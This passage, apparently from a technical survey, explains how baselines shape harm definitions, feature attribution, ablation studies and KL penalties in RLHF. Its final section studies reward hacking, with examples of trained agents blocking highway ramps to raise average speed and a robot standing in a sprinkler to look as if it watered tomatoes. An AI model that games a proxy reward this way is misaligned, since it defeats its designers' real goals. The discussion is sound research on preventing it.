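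Averaging over the outcomes an action might have gives its expected harm and expected benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that these always satisfy

expected utility of a − expected utility of ā = expected benefit of a − expected harm of a

An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between a small benefit with no harm and a large benefit with some harm if the net improvement is the same.

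The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. In the model, three traits are independent: whether a patient would survive untreated, whether treatment 1 works on them, and whether they are allergic to treatment 2. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have survived under the default.

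| Action | Survival | Harm, default no treatment | Harm, default treatment 1 | Harm, default treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |

If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 is harmless, because the patients it fails to cure do as well as they would have done untreated. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, half of whom would have lived without it, so its harm is 0.1. Its benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for treatment 1, so both treatments improve survival by a net 0.3.

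If treatment 1 is standard care, it becomes the default, and doing nothing harms the patients who die untreated but whom treatment 1 would have cured. Half of patients die untreated, and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those, so the harm is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This assumes that whether treatment 1 cures a patient is independent of whether that patient would have died untreated. If treatment 1 worked mostly on people who would have recovered anyway, the harm of withholding it could be as low as 0.1, in which case only 60% of patients would survive with it.

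The harm of 0.1 for treatment 2 rests on the same kind of assumption. A clinical trial could establish that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% with treatment 2, but not whether the patients who died from the treatment would otherwise have lived. Without a causal model, the survival rates show only that the harm is between 0, if all of those patients would have died anyway, and 0.2, if all of them would have lived.

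Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action would do at least as well on average with less expected harm. They prove that for any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes, as ordinary reward functions do, the environment can change so that maximising the objective can lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains. The result requires at least two alternatives to the default, and the person's preferences must depend on outcomes and not just on the choice of action. The proof constructs environments with identical outcome statistics, in which an action kills the same number of patients but not the same patients. The objective ranks the actions identically in all of these environments, so maximising it can lead to a strictly harmful action in at least one.

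### Penalising harm in decisions

To make an agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility of each outcome, where h is the harm and λ is its weight. With λ = 1, the agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only if it also brings at least two extra units of expected benefit.

They illustrate this with an AI assistant that manages an investment for Alice. Her $80 investment has an expected return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

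An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, however heavy the penalty, although the trade can only help Alice. With a heavy enough penalty, it cancels her investment, because it treats market fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never shrinks or cancels the investment. It makes the $10 trade if λ is above about 12, but with a lower λ it multiplies the investment by 20, like the first assistant.

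All of this depends on the default. If the default action were to cancel the investment, leaving Alice's money where she put it would harm her whenever the return fell below $80.

The dose study applies the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Richens and colleagues took a published model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. They used a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Accepting a 0.2% smaller average effect halved the expected harm, and accepting a 2% smaller effect reduced it by 90%.

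These are large percentages of a small expected harm. The model's published parameters imply that at 19.3 mg the average improvement is about 10 points on the symptom scale, while the expected harm is about 0.005 points. This is why λ has to be so large to move the dose by 2 mg. The model assumes that a patient's random variation, apart from their response to the drug, would have been the same without treatment. Trial data can't confirm this assumption, but it is part of the reason the expected harm is so small, because it makes the variation cancel out of the comparison.

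The default also matters here. If 19.3 mg were already the standard dose and served as the default, then under the same model a reduction to 17.3 mg would have an expected harm of about 0.3 points, because some patients respond better to the higher dose. This is roughly fifty times the harm of 19.3 mg relative to no drug. A doctor who wanted to minimise harm would therefore lower the dose if the default were no drug, but keep it at 19.3 mg if that were the default.

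### Omission and preemption in the formula

The omission problem is easy to handle once the default is an explicit input. When Alice is a friend merely considering giving Bob the clubs, Richens and colleagues set the default to not giving them, so keeping them does no harm. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms him. The choice of default therefore depends on what Alice owes Bob, although the formula itself contains no moral terms.

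In a case of preemption, Alice steals Bob's clubs, but Eve would have stolen them if Alice hadn't. If the default is not to steal them, the formula gives zero harm, because Bob loses his clubs either way. Richens and colleagues therefore add another input, which lets the user restrict the comparison to particular causal paths. If we hold fixed that Eve didn't actually steal anything and change only what Alice did, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice's direct harm is the full value of the clubs.

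No single rule for which causal paths to count gives the expected answer in every case. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal model. Richens and colleagues think that Alice intuitively harms Bob in the theft but not in the shooting, so they count only the direct path for the theft and all paths for the shooting. Their formula agrees with intuition in both cases, but this agreement isn't evidence for the intuitions, because the intuitions determined which paths to include.

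### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being against which outcomes are judged. On their definition, an action harms someone if the person ends up below the default utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

This definition of harm uses a notion of causation designed for preemption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he hadn't had the heart attack, but it didn't in fact kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The definition of causation lets us hold any variables at their actual values, so nobody has to select a path for each case.

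Whether an omission counts as harm depends on the default utility. Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs from Batman, so the default is his life without them, and not receiving them doesn't put him below it. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default could include the clubs. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default, and think a definition of harm should make disagreement about it visible.

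The second condition is needed because the default can be impossible to achieve. For example, surgery may give a patient with an incurable disease a few more good years. The patient is still worse off than the default of full health, but no alternative would have led to a better outcome, so the surgery does no harm.

Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle on a highway. It will hit the vehicle within 8 seconds, but the system allows its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take control. The car doesn't alert him and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him far more severely. The car still harmed Bob relative to a default of no injury, because he would have been unhurt without the swerve if we hold fixed that the car never hit the vehicle. Beckers and colleagues add a narrower category, strict harm, which also requires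 that the alternative wouldn't have turned out worse with nothing held fixed. The swerve isn't a strict harm compared with staying on course. Bob claims he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes an alert as an alternative, the swerve is a strict harm.

When harm is defined relative to a default action, the same dispute is about which action to use. The car benefited Bob if the default is staying on course, but it harmed him if the default is alerting him and he is as good a driver as he thinks.

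### Where the two definitions disagree

Researchers disagree about whether treatment 1 harms patients. Beckers and colleagues allow a comparison with any available alternative to establish harm. By their definition, treatment 1 harmed the patients who died after it but would have survived with treatment 2, who make up 16% of patients in the independent model. Richens and colleagues compare treatment 1 with no treatment and find no harm. They argue that people normally assess medicines this way. If a drug works less well than another for some patients, people would call it less beneficial for them, but not harmful unless it did worse than no drug.

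In their second case, a soldier is drowning. An officer on the riverbank could swim out to him, but one enemy sharpshooter will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, so under the counterfactual definition the officer did not harm him. Under the other definition, we may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank.

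The disagreement can also go the other way. Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If the default utility is the $1 that Bob started with, he ends up at the default, so Alice didn't harm him. Richens and colleagues hold Eve's gift fixed and find that Alice harmed him by the amount she stole.

Beckers and colleagues think that Richens and colleagues' definition gives the wrong answer for the patient with the rare allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the definition implies that there was no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be the correct action. To determine whether the drug harmed the patient, they would make no treatment the default, and then the answer is yes. The formula can give either answer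 depending on the default, so the disagreement is about how to choose it.

Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to select causal paths can tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to select them. Richens and colleagues object that a default utility can be just as hard to justify in advance. They add that Beckers and colleagues' definition requires a search through possible actions and combinations of fixed facts, which quickly becomes impractical. That definition can't handle the dose study, where the dose can take any value in a range. Beckers and colleagues expect most real questions about harm to need only small models.

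### Defaults for AI systems

For software that advises people, an obvious candidate for the default is the decision the person would have made without it. Suppose a diagnostic tool gives doctors a short list of possible diseases and requires them to pick one. Doctors might be right 70% of the time alone and 80% of the time with the tool. The tool could produce that gain by preventing a wrong diagnosis for 15% of patients and causing one for another 5%, whose doctors would have been right alone but whose disease was missing from the list. Average accuracy shows only the net gain, but measured against the unaided doctor, the tool has an expected harm of 0.05.

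People who agree on what happened may still disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues imagine an automated system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors, but misses an operable tumour in one patient, who dies. The family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis, which would probably have saved the patient. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy overall, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

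A reinforcement learning agent acts many times, so its default has to be a policy. Richens and colleagues allow for this, but they prove their main results for single actions. To limit the harm an agent does over a whole task, a designer must also decide whether the default policy takes over from the start or only from the latest step. That decision can greatly affect what the agent does, as in the example of the agent that rescued a vase and put it back on the belt.

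## Attribution methods compare an input with missing information

Someone assessing harm can usually name an alternative, such as another treatment or standard care. The alternative to a model's input is less obvious. For example, if we want to know which pixels led a classifier to label a photo "goldfinch", the situation doesn't determine which other photo to use as the baseline. In attribution research, the usual view is that the baseline should represent missing information.

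Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justified this comparison by the way people assign blame. When we blame something for an outcome, they say, we implicitly compare that outcome with what happens when the thing is absent. Most networks can't accept an input with a part missing unless they were trained with a special mask token, so some ordinary input has to stand in for absence. They suggest an all-black image for image classifiers and, for text models, setting the numbers that represent each word to zero.

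"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attribution scores describe the input alone. A default action in a harm definition doesn't have to meet this condition, since standard care can lead to any health score. The baseline for attribution should also contain no signal. For example, someone could alter a photo of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that photo were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the attribution scores would partly reflect the microscope. A black image or an image of random noise contains no such signal.

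### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method called integrated gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature of the input changes slightly. The gradient at the input can be misleading. Suppose a model's output equals its only input, x, until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When x is 2, the gradient is 0, so a method that relied on it would give x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

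Integrated gradients instead follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α rises from 0 to 1, the point at which we take the gradient moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along this path, and the factor in front of it is the distance that the feature moved.

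In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a baseline of 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole path and the score is 0, because the output is already 1 at the baseline.

When there are several features, their scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. It holds because each score is the sum of one feature's effects over all the small steps along the path, and the effects of all the features together take the output from F(x′) to F(x). The total is a simple subtraction, as in the health score example, and the method divides it among the features.

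Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by the lower of two ratings, one for income and one for credit history. An applicant has 1 for income and 3 for credit history, so the output is 1. If the baseline is 0 for both, the ratings are α and 3α at a fraction α of the way along the path from the baseline to the input. Income is the lower rating all along the path, so the output's gradient is 1 with respect to income and 0 with respect to credit history. The attribution is therefore 1 × 1 = 1 for income and 3 × 0 = 0 for credit history.

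A baseline of 3 for income and 0 for credit history also gives an output of 0, so it passes the check. Along the path from this baseline, income falls from 3 to 1 while credit history rises from 0 to 3. Credit history is the lower rating for the first 60% of the path and scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Income is lower for the other 40% and scores −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. The total is still 1, but income, which received the whole score before, now counts against the applicant.

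### Shapley values with one baseline or many

Shapley values divide up the total differently. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's total among its players. When we apply them to a model, the features are the players, and a feature joins the game by switching from its baseline value to its actual value. Its score is the average change in the output when it joins, taken over every order in which the features could join.

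Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the version with a single baseline "baseline Shapley". If S is the set of features that have joined so far, the output at that stage is

v(S) = f(values from x for the features in S, values from x′ for the rest)

In the lender's model, suppose the baseline is 0 for both ratings. If income changes to its actual value first, the output stays at 0 because credit history is still 0. The output rises to 1 when credit history changes too, so credit history gets all the credit. In the other order, income gets it. Averaging the two orders gives each rating ½, whereas integrated gradients gave income everything. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Even with an agreed baseline, which fixes the total credit, methods can divide that credit differently.

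Random-baseline Shapley draws the baseline from a distribution, such as the training data, and averages the resulting scores. Suppose half of the lender's reference applicants are rated 0 for both income and credit history, and the other half are rated 0 for income and 3 for credit history. With the first group as the baseline, income and credit history each score ½. With the second group, only income differs, so income scores 1 and credit history scores 0. The averages are ¾ for income and ¼ for credit history. They add up to the actual output minus the average output for the reference applicants, but someone still has to choose the reference applicants.

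Another version keeps the features in S at their actual values and averages the output over the training examples that share those values. This can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model outputs y² whatever the value of x. Nearly all of the data has x = 1, with y equal to 1 or 2 equally often, but in one very rare case x and y are both 5. The average output is about 2.5. Knowing that x is 5 identifies the rare case and raises the expected output to 25. Knowing that y is 5 does the same, so the two features split the increase equally and each scores about 11.25. Baseline Shapley would give x a score of 0 with any baseline, because changing x never changes the output.

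Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model that predicts how diabetes progresses. The model used only three of its ten features, but this version of the Shapley value gave non-zero scores to the other seven. "Missing" can mean that the model receives a neutral value, or that an observer doesn't know the value. In the second sense, the scores depend on how features are correlated in the data as well as on the model.

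### Why a black baseline gives dark pixels no credit

A black pixel has the same value in the input as in a black baseline, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 and the pixel's score is 0, however much the network relies on it. Baseline Shapley also gives the pixel a score of 0, because switching a pixel to the value it already has does not change the network's output.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the journal Distill, illustrated this with the image classifier Inception V4. The network correctly identified a killer whale, but integrated gradients with a black baseline assigned no importance to the black parts of the animal. Any other single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour.

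The article also gives a medical example in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and the baseline is zero for every feature. If a patient's blood sugar is zero, it receives no attribution for the model's prediction of high risk, although that level would be fatal. Zero is an extreme value for blood sugar, so it represents missing information poorly.

The meaning of zero can also depend on the units. Sundararajan and Najmi hold that scores shouldn't depend on whether a model takes temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The scores stay the same if we convert the baseline along with the input. But someone who sets the baseline to zero in both scales will get different scores, because 20°C is 20 Celsius degrees above 0°C and about 38 Celsius degrees above 0°F.

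The Distill article compared several ways to avoid the problem with black pixels. One was to set each pixel to whichever extreme was further from its value. Every pixel then differs from its baseline, but the baseline resembles a high-contrast photographic negative and contains a lot of information about the original. Another was to blur the image, which removes fine detail and keeps the broad areas of colour. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so they tend to get little credit, and edges and textures get more.

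Random noise removes nearly all the information in the image, but it looks unlike anything in the network's training data. A noise pixel can also match the real one by chance, so the researchers averaged the scores over many noise images. They also tried adding noise to the original image, but weak noise leaves the baseline close to the original. Finally, they sampled baselines from the training images, which compared a black pixel with the colours other photos had in the same place. The average training image, another common baseline, has the same problem with different pixels, because those that happen to have the average value get no credit.

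To compare these options, the researchers scored the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images. They then replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how quickly the network's score for the correct label fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. The test may favour baselines that resemble the replacement pixels. When the researchers instead replaced a whole box around the centre of the high-scoring area, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores.

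Looking at the resulting pictures is not a reliable test either. The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after encoding the answer in the brightness of each image's top left corner. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a convincing outline of the digit. Integrated gradients averaged over training images highlighted the corner, which the network used. The article didn't conclude that any one baseline was best.

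### Replacing activations inside a network

Researchers also have to choose a baseline when they measure the importance of a network's parts. Most language models are built from attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. Researchers ablate one of these components by replacing its output with a baseline value, and they measure its importance by how much the model's output changes.

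Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes information that the component was passing on about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so the rest of the network responds as if to a different prompt, or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of importance should capture only deletion.

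To compare the common types of ablation, suppose a component's activation is 4 for half of all prompts and 6 for the other half, the output equals the activation, and the damage is the squared error. For counterfactual ablation, assume the matched prompt always comes from the other half.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes | What it leaves or adds | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
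| Zero | 0 | Everything the component supplies, including what is the same for every prompt | Nothing from the component, but the network may respond to the zero itself | 26 |
| Mean | The average activation, here 5 | Differences between prompts | What the prompts have in common | 1 |
| Resample | The activation from a randomly chosen prompt | Information about the current prompt | What the prompts have in common, plus details of the other prompt | 2 |
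| Counterfactual | The activation from a matched prompt with a relevant detail changed | That detail | The rest of the current prompt, plus the changed detail | 4 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average, here 5 | Information about the current prompt | Any constant signal that helps the network | 1 |

Zero ablation does so much damage here because it removes the average level of 5 as well as the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Mean and optimal ablation coincide because the example is simple. They can differ in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant step by step to reduce the damage.

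Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. Resampling, for example, uses a different value each time, so its damage is an average over many constants and can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove all information about the current prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from these methods to spoofing. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, which can leave useful information about the prompt.

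Optimal ablation treats a component as important only if it carries information that varies between prompts. If a component supplies the same essential value every time, optimal ablation supplies that value too, so the component's measured importance is zero. Zero ablation would show that the network can't work without the component.

### How much the replacement value matters

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task where it must complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives an apple to someone, the answer is John. The matched prompts for counterfactual ablation used other names chosen at random.

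For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33% of the damage under mean ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 11% of that under zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. The order of the components was more stable. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which is 1 when two methods put the components in the same order, was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and only 0.59 for zero ablation.

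The replacement value also affects conclusions about circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think performs a particular task. They test it by ablating the rest of the network. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit with 1,000 connections had a KL divergence from the full model that was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

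Researchers had already worked out a circuit for the name task by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that an automated search found did 29% less damage than the handmade one, so the handmade circuit looked fairly good. Under the other types of ablation, the search found smaller circuits that did about 85% less damage. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation. Their argument depends on the assumption that people who had studied the mechanism closely probably included the right components.

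They also changed the baseline in a method for locating stored facts. Researchers disturb the words "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt, then restore activations from the undisturbed run to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris". When they used random noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20% of the lost probability. When they replaced the words with an optimal constant instead, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 43%. For groups of layers around the middle of the network, recovery averaged 7% with noise and 2% with the constant, so the constant showed much more clearly where the information was.

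Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that no two of the seven earlier studies they examined had ablated in the same way. The circuit for the name task recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name when its discoverers tested it with mean ablation. With other reasonable ways of ablating, the figure rose above 100% or fell below 0%.

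The replacement value explains only part of that range. Miller and colleagues also varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, and whether they did so at every word. When those choices were held fixed, resample ablation gave lower figures than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Their term "resample" includes matched prompts that Li and Janson would call counterfactual.

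Another of their tasks shows how a replacement can insert a wrong answer. The model had to say whether an athlete played football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With resample ablation it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Someone who expected an ablated model to perform at chance would misinterpret this result.

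In other cases, two baselines give different answers and neither is wrong. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program instead of trained, so they knew its algorithm exactly. It outputs, at each place in a string of letters, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every string. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which removes this information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Three automated methods that resampled activations, or approximated doing so, failed to recover the circuit defined by zero ablation but perfectly recovered the one defined by resampling.

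Miller and colleagues conclude that choosing an ablation is part of defining the task. A researcher who wants the circuit for the name task to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should use zero ablation. One who wants only the part that makes it produce the right name should use mean ablation. Li and Janson, by contrast, look for a single best replacement value. The tiny transformer supports Miller and colleagues, since each of its two circuits is correct for a different question. The sports task supports Li and Janson's worry about spoofing, because the replacement itself produces the score of zero.

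### Findings that hold under more than one baseline

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models of up to 4 billion parameters. Some circuits consisted of whole components, and others of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. To test whether a task's circuit was specific to that task, they compared the effect of ablating it with the effect of ablating the circuits for other tasks. They repeated their main tests with a second type of ablation.

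With zero ablation, ablating a task's own component-level circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For neuron-level circuits, the gap was 29.4 points. The gap was also much larger for neurons with mean ablation, at 36.1 points versus 1.6 for components. Accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for components and 0.86 for neurons. A second method of finding circuits also gave larger gaps for neurons, with 26.8 points versus 5.4 under zero ablation and 30.7 versus 6.9 under mean ablation.

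Some finer results did change. In one Llama model, the component-level gap went from −0.6 to 2.9 points. Li and Subramani also measured how much more accuracy a model lost when they ablated a circuit than when they ablated a random set of the same size, as a share of its normal accuracy. For neuron-level circuits found with the second method, this share fell from 0.49 to 0.36 in another Llama model.

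The repeated tests used the same circuits, so they show that the conclusions don't depend on the replacement value used in testing, but not whether a different baseline in the search would have found other circuits. One of the two search methods is a form of integrated gradients that uses an altered prompt as its baseline. For the same task, the two methods found component-level circuits that shared only 23% of their combined components.

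Two types of ablation can also agree because they share a fault. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ablated 12 blocks of an image classifier one at a time and tested it on 50,000 images. Mean and resample ablation ranked the blocks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. They then shuffled the values of the change made by mean ablation, so that it stayed exactly the same size but no longer matched what the block had computed. On average, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points, and the effect of the shuffled change differed by only 0.016 points. Most of the damage therefore depended on the size and location of the change rather than on the information removed.

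The same test did show that losing information mattered in other classifiers. In DeiT-Small, mean ablation of a single layer lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did. Information also mattered in the original classifier when Kousar and Zia ablated all six of its attention blocks together. Accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 points for shuffled changes of the same size, so the blocks together carried information that the tests on single blocks did not detect.

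## KL penalties compare a trained model with a trusted one

People have already seen how the reference policy in a KL penalty behaves and found it acceptable, so it carries a lot of information about good behaviour that the reward leaves out. That information makes it useful as a baseline, whereas a good baseline in attribution contains as little information as possible.

The case for keeping a trained model close to a trusted one starts from how people design rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers usually imagine some range of behaviour and choose a reward that captures their goal within that range. In one of its examples, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic on a simulated highway. The goal is to shorten everyone's commute, but a designer might reward average speed instead, which is a reasonable proxy, or stand-in, because faster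 traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. Cars trained only to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which sped up the highway traffic but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so normal driving would not have exposed the flaw in the reward.

Learned rewards have the same limitation. In RLHF, people usually compare replies from the model as it was before RLHF, so the reward model's scores are most reliable for similar replies. Training can raise the proxy reward at the expense of the real goal, which researchers call reward hacking. A KL penalty keeps the model near the behaviour for which the reward was reasonable.

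### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a reply drawn from π, r is its reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the price of drifting away from it. Written out as a sum over all possible replies, this is

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

To find the best policy, we define a new distribution

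π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the sum turns the objective into

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, in which each reply's probability is its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as tilting the reference towards replies with a high reward.

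Suppose there are only two possible replies, and the reference gives the common one a probability of 0.99 and the rare one 0.01. The rare reply is better, with a reward of 1 instead of 0. If β is 0.5, we multiply 0.01 by e², or about 7.39, which gives 0.074. The common reply stays at 0.99. After rescaling, the rare reply has a probability of about 7%, so the trained model still gives the worse reply 93% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the rare reply above 99%, as would a large enough reward. Changing the reference also has a large effect. If it had given both replies the same probability, the better one would have reached 88% with β still at 0.5.

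A reply with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, because giving it any probability would make the KL divergence infinite, and no finite reward could compensate. Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so exact zeros are rare, but tiny probabilities have nearly the same effect. With β at 0.5, a reply to which the reference gives one chance in a billion needs a reward advantage of more than 10 to reach a 50% chance. The penalty therefore keeps out bizarre replies that happen to fool the reward model, along with good replies that the reference would almost never have given.

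The reference can matter even when the penalty is very weak. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference assigns a probability of 0.3 to one correct solution, 0.1 to another, and 0.6 to wrong answers. As the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches 0.75 for the first solution and 0.25 for the second, which preserves the reference's three-to-one ratio. When β is exactly zero, the reference drops out of the objective, and any split between the two solutions is equally good. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends treating the penalty mainly as a way to specify a target distribution.

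### A definition of reward hacking based on a reference

Reward hacking is hard to define precisely. A definition has to exclude rewards that were never sensible proxies. For example, maximizing the exact opposite of what we want would lead to terrible results, but nobody would call that hacking. A definition also needs a threshold, because a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hacked one. Under one earlier definition, a proxy was unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which almost no real proxy is.

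Laidlaw and colleagues settle both questions with a reference they call the base policy. A reward is a good proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic example, the base policy is a standard model of human driving. Average speed correlates with short commutes under that policy, so it is a good proxy. The cars that block the ramps earn less true reward than human drivers, so they are hacking the reward.

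Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in four other settings:

- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulator of patients with diabetes, the policy doses insulin, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- For a chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger, more robust one represents the true reward.
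- In a gridworld, a robot should water tomatoes, but it also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimizing the proxy alone pushed the true reward below the base policy's level. Because the base policy sets the threshold, a trained policy can easily avoid the label if the base policy is weak.

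They also prove a guarantee. The true reward improves on the base policy by at least an amount that rises with the gain in proxy reward and falls as behaviour moves away from the base policy. If c is the correlation between the two rewards, then

true gain ≥ (1/c) × [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²)]

The gains in proxy reward and true reward are both measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Like KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far one distribution departs from another. Suppose the correlation between the two rewards is 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the guaranteed minimum is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

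The guarantee covers only policies that do things the base policy does at least occasionally. To apply it, a designer must estimate the correlation, which takes some knowledge of the true reward. The guarantee doesn't ensure that any improvement is possible. If the correlation is perfect, the term with χ² disappears and the policy needs no anchor.

### Penalizing choices or where they lead

The χ² in this guarantee compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with earlier steps counting for more. The KL penalty in RLHF instead measures how far the trained policy's action distribution is from the reference's in each situation the trained policy reaches.

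In the insulin simulator, a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy gets only a small penalty on action distributions, because its choice at each step is almost the same. But the differences add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A side-effect penalty without rollouts misses delayed damage in much the same way, because it also measures one step at a time.

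For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent, since the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They can differ once a model holds a conversation or uses tools.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of penalty, measuring deviation with KL and with χ². The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), using the weight for each penalty that led to the highest true reward.

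| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
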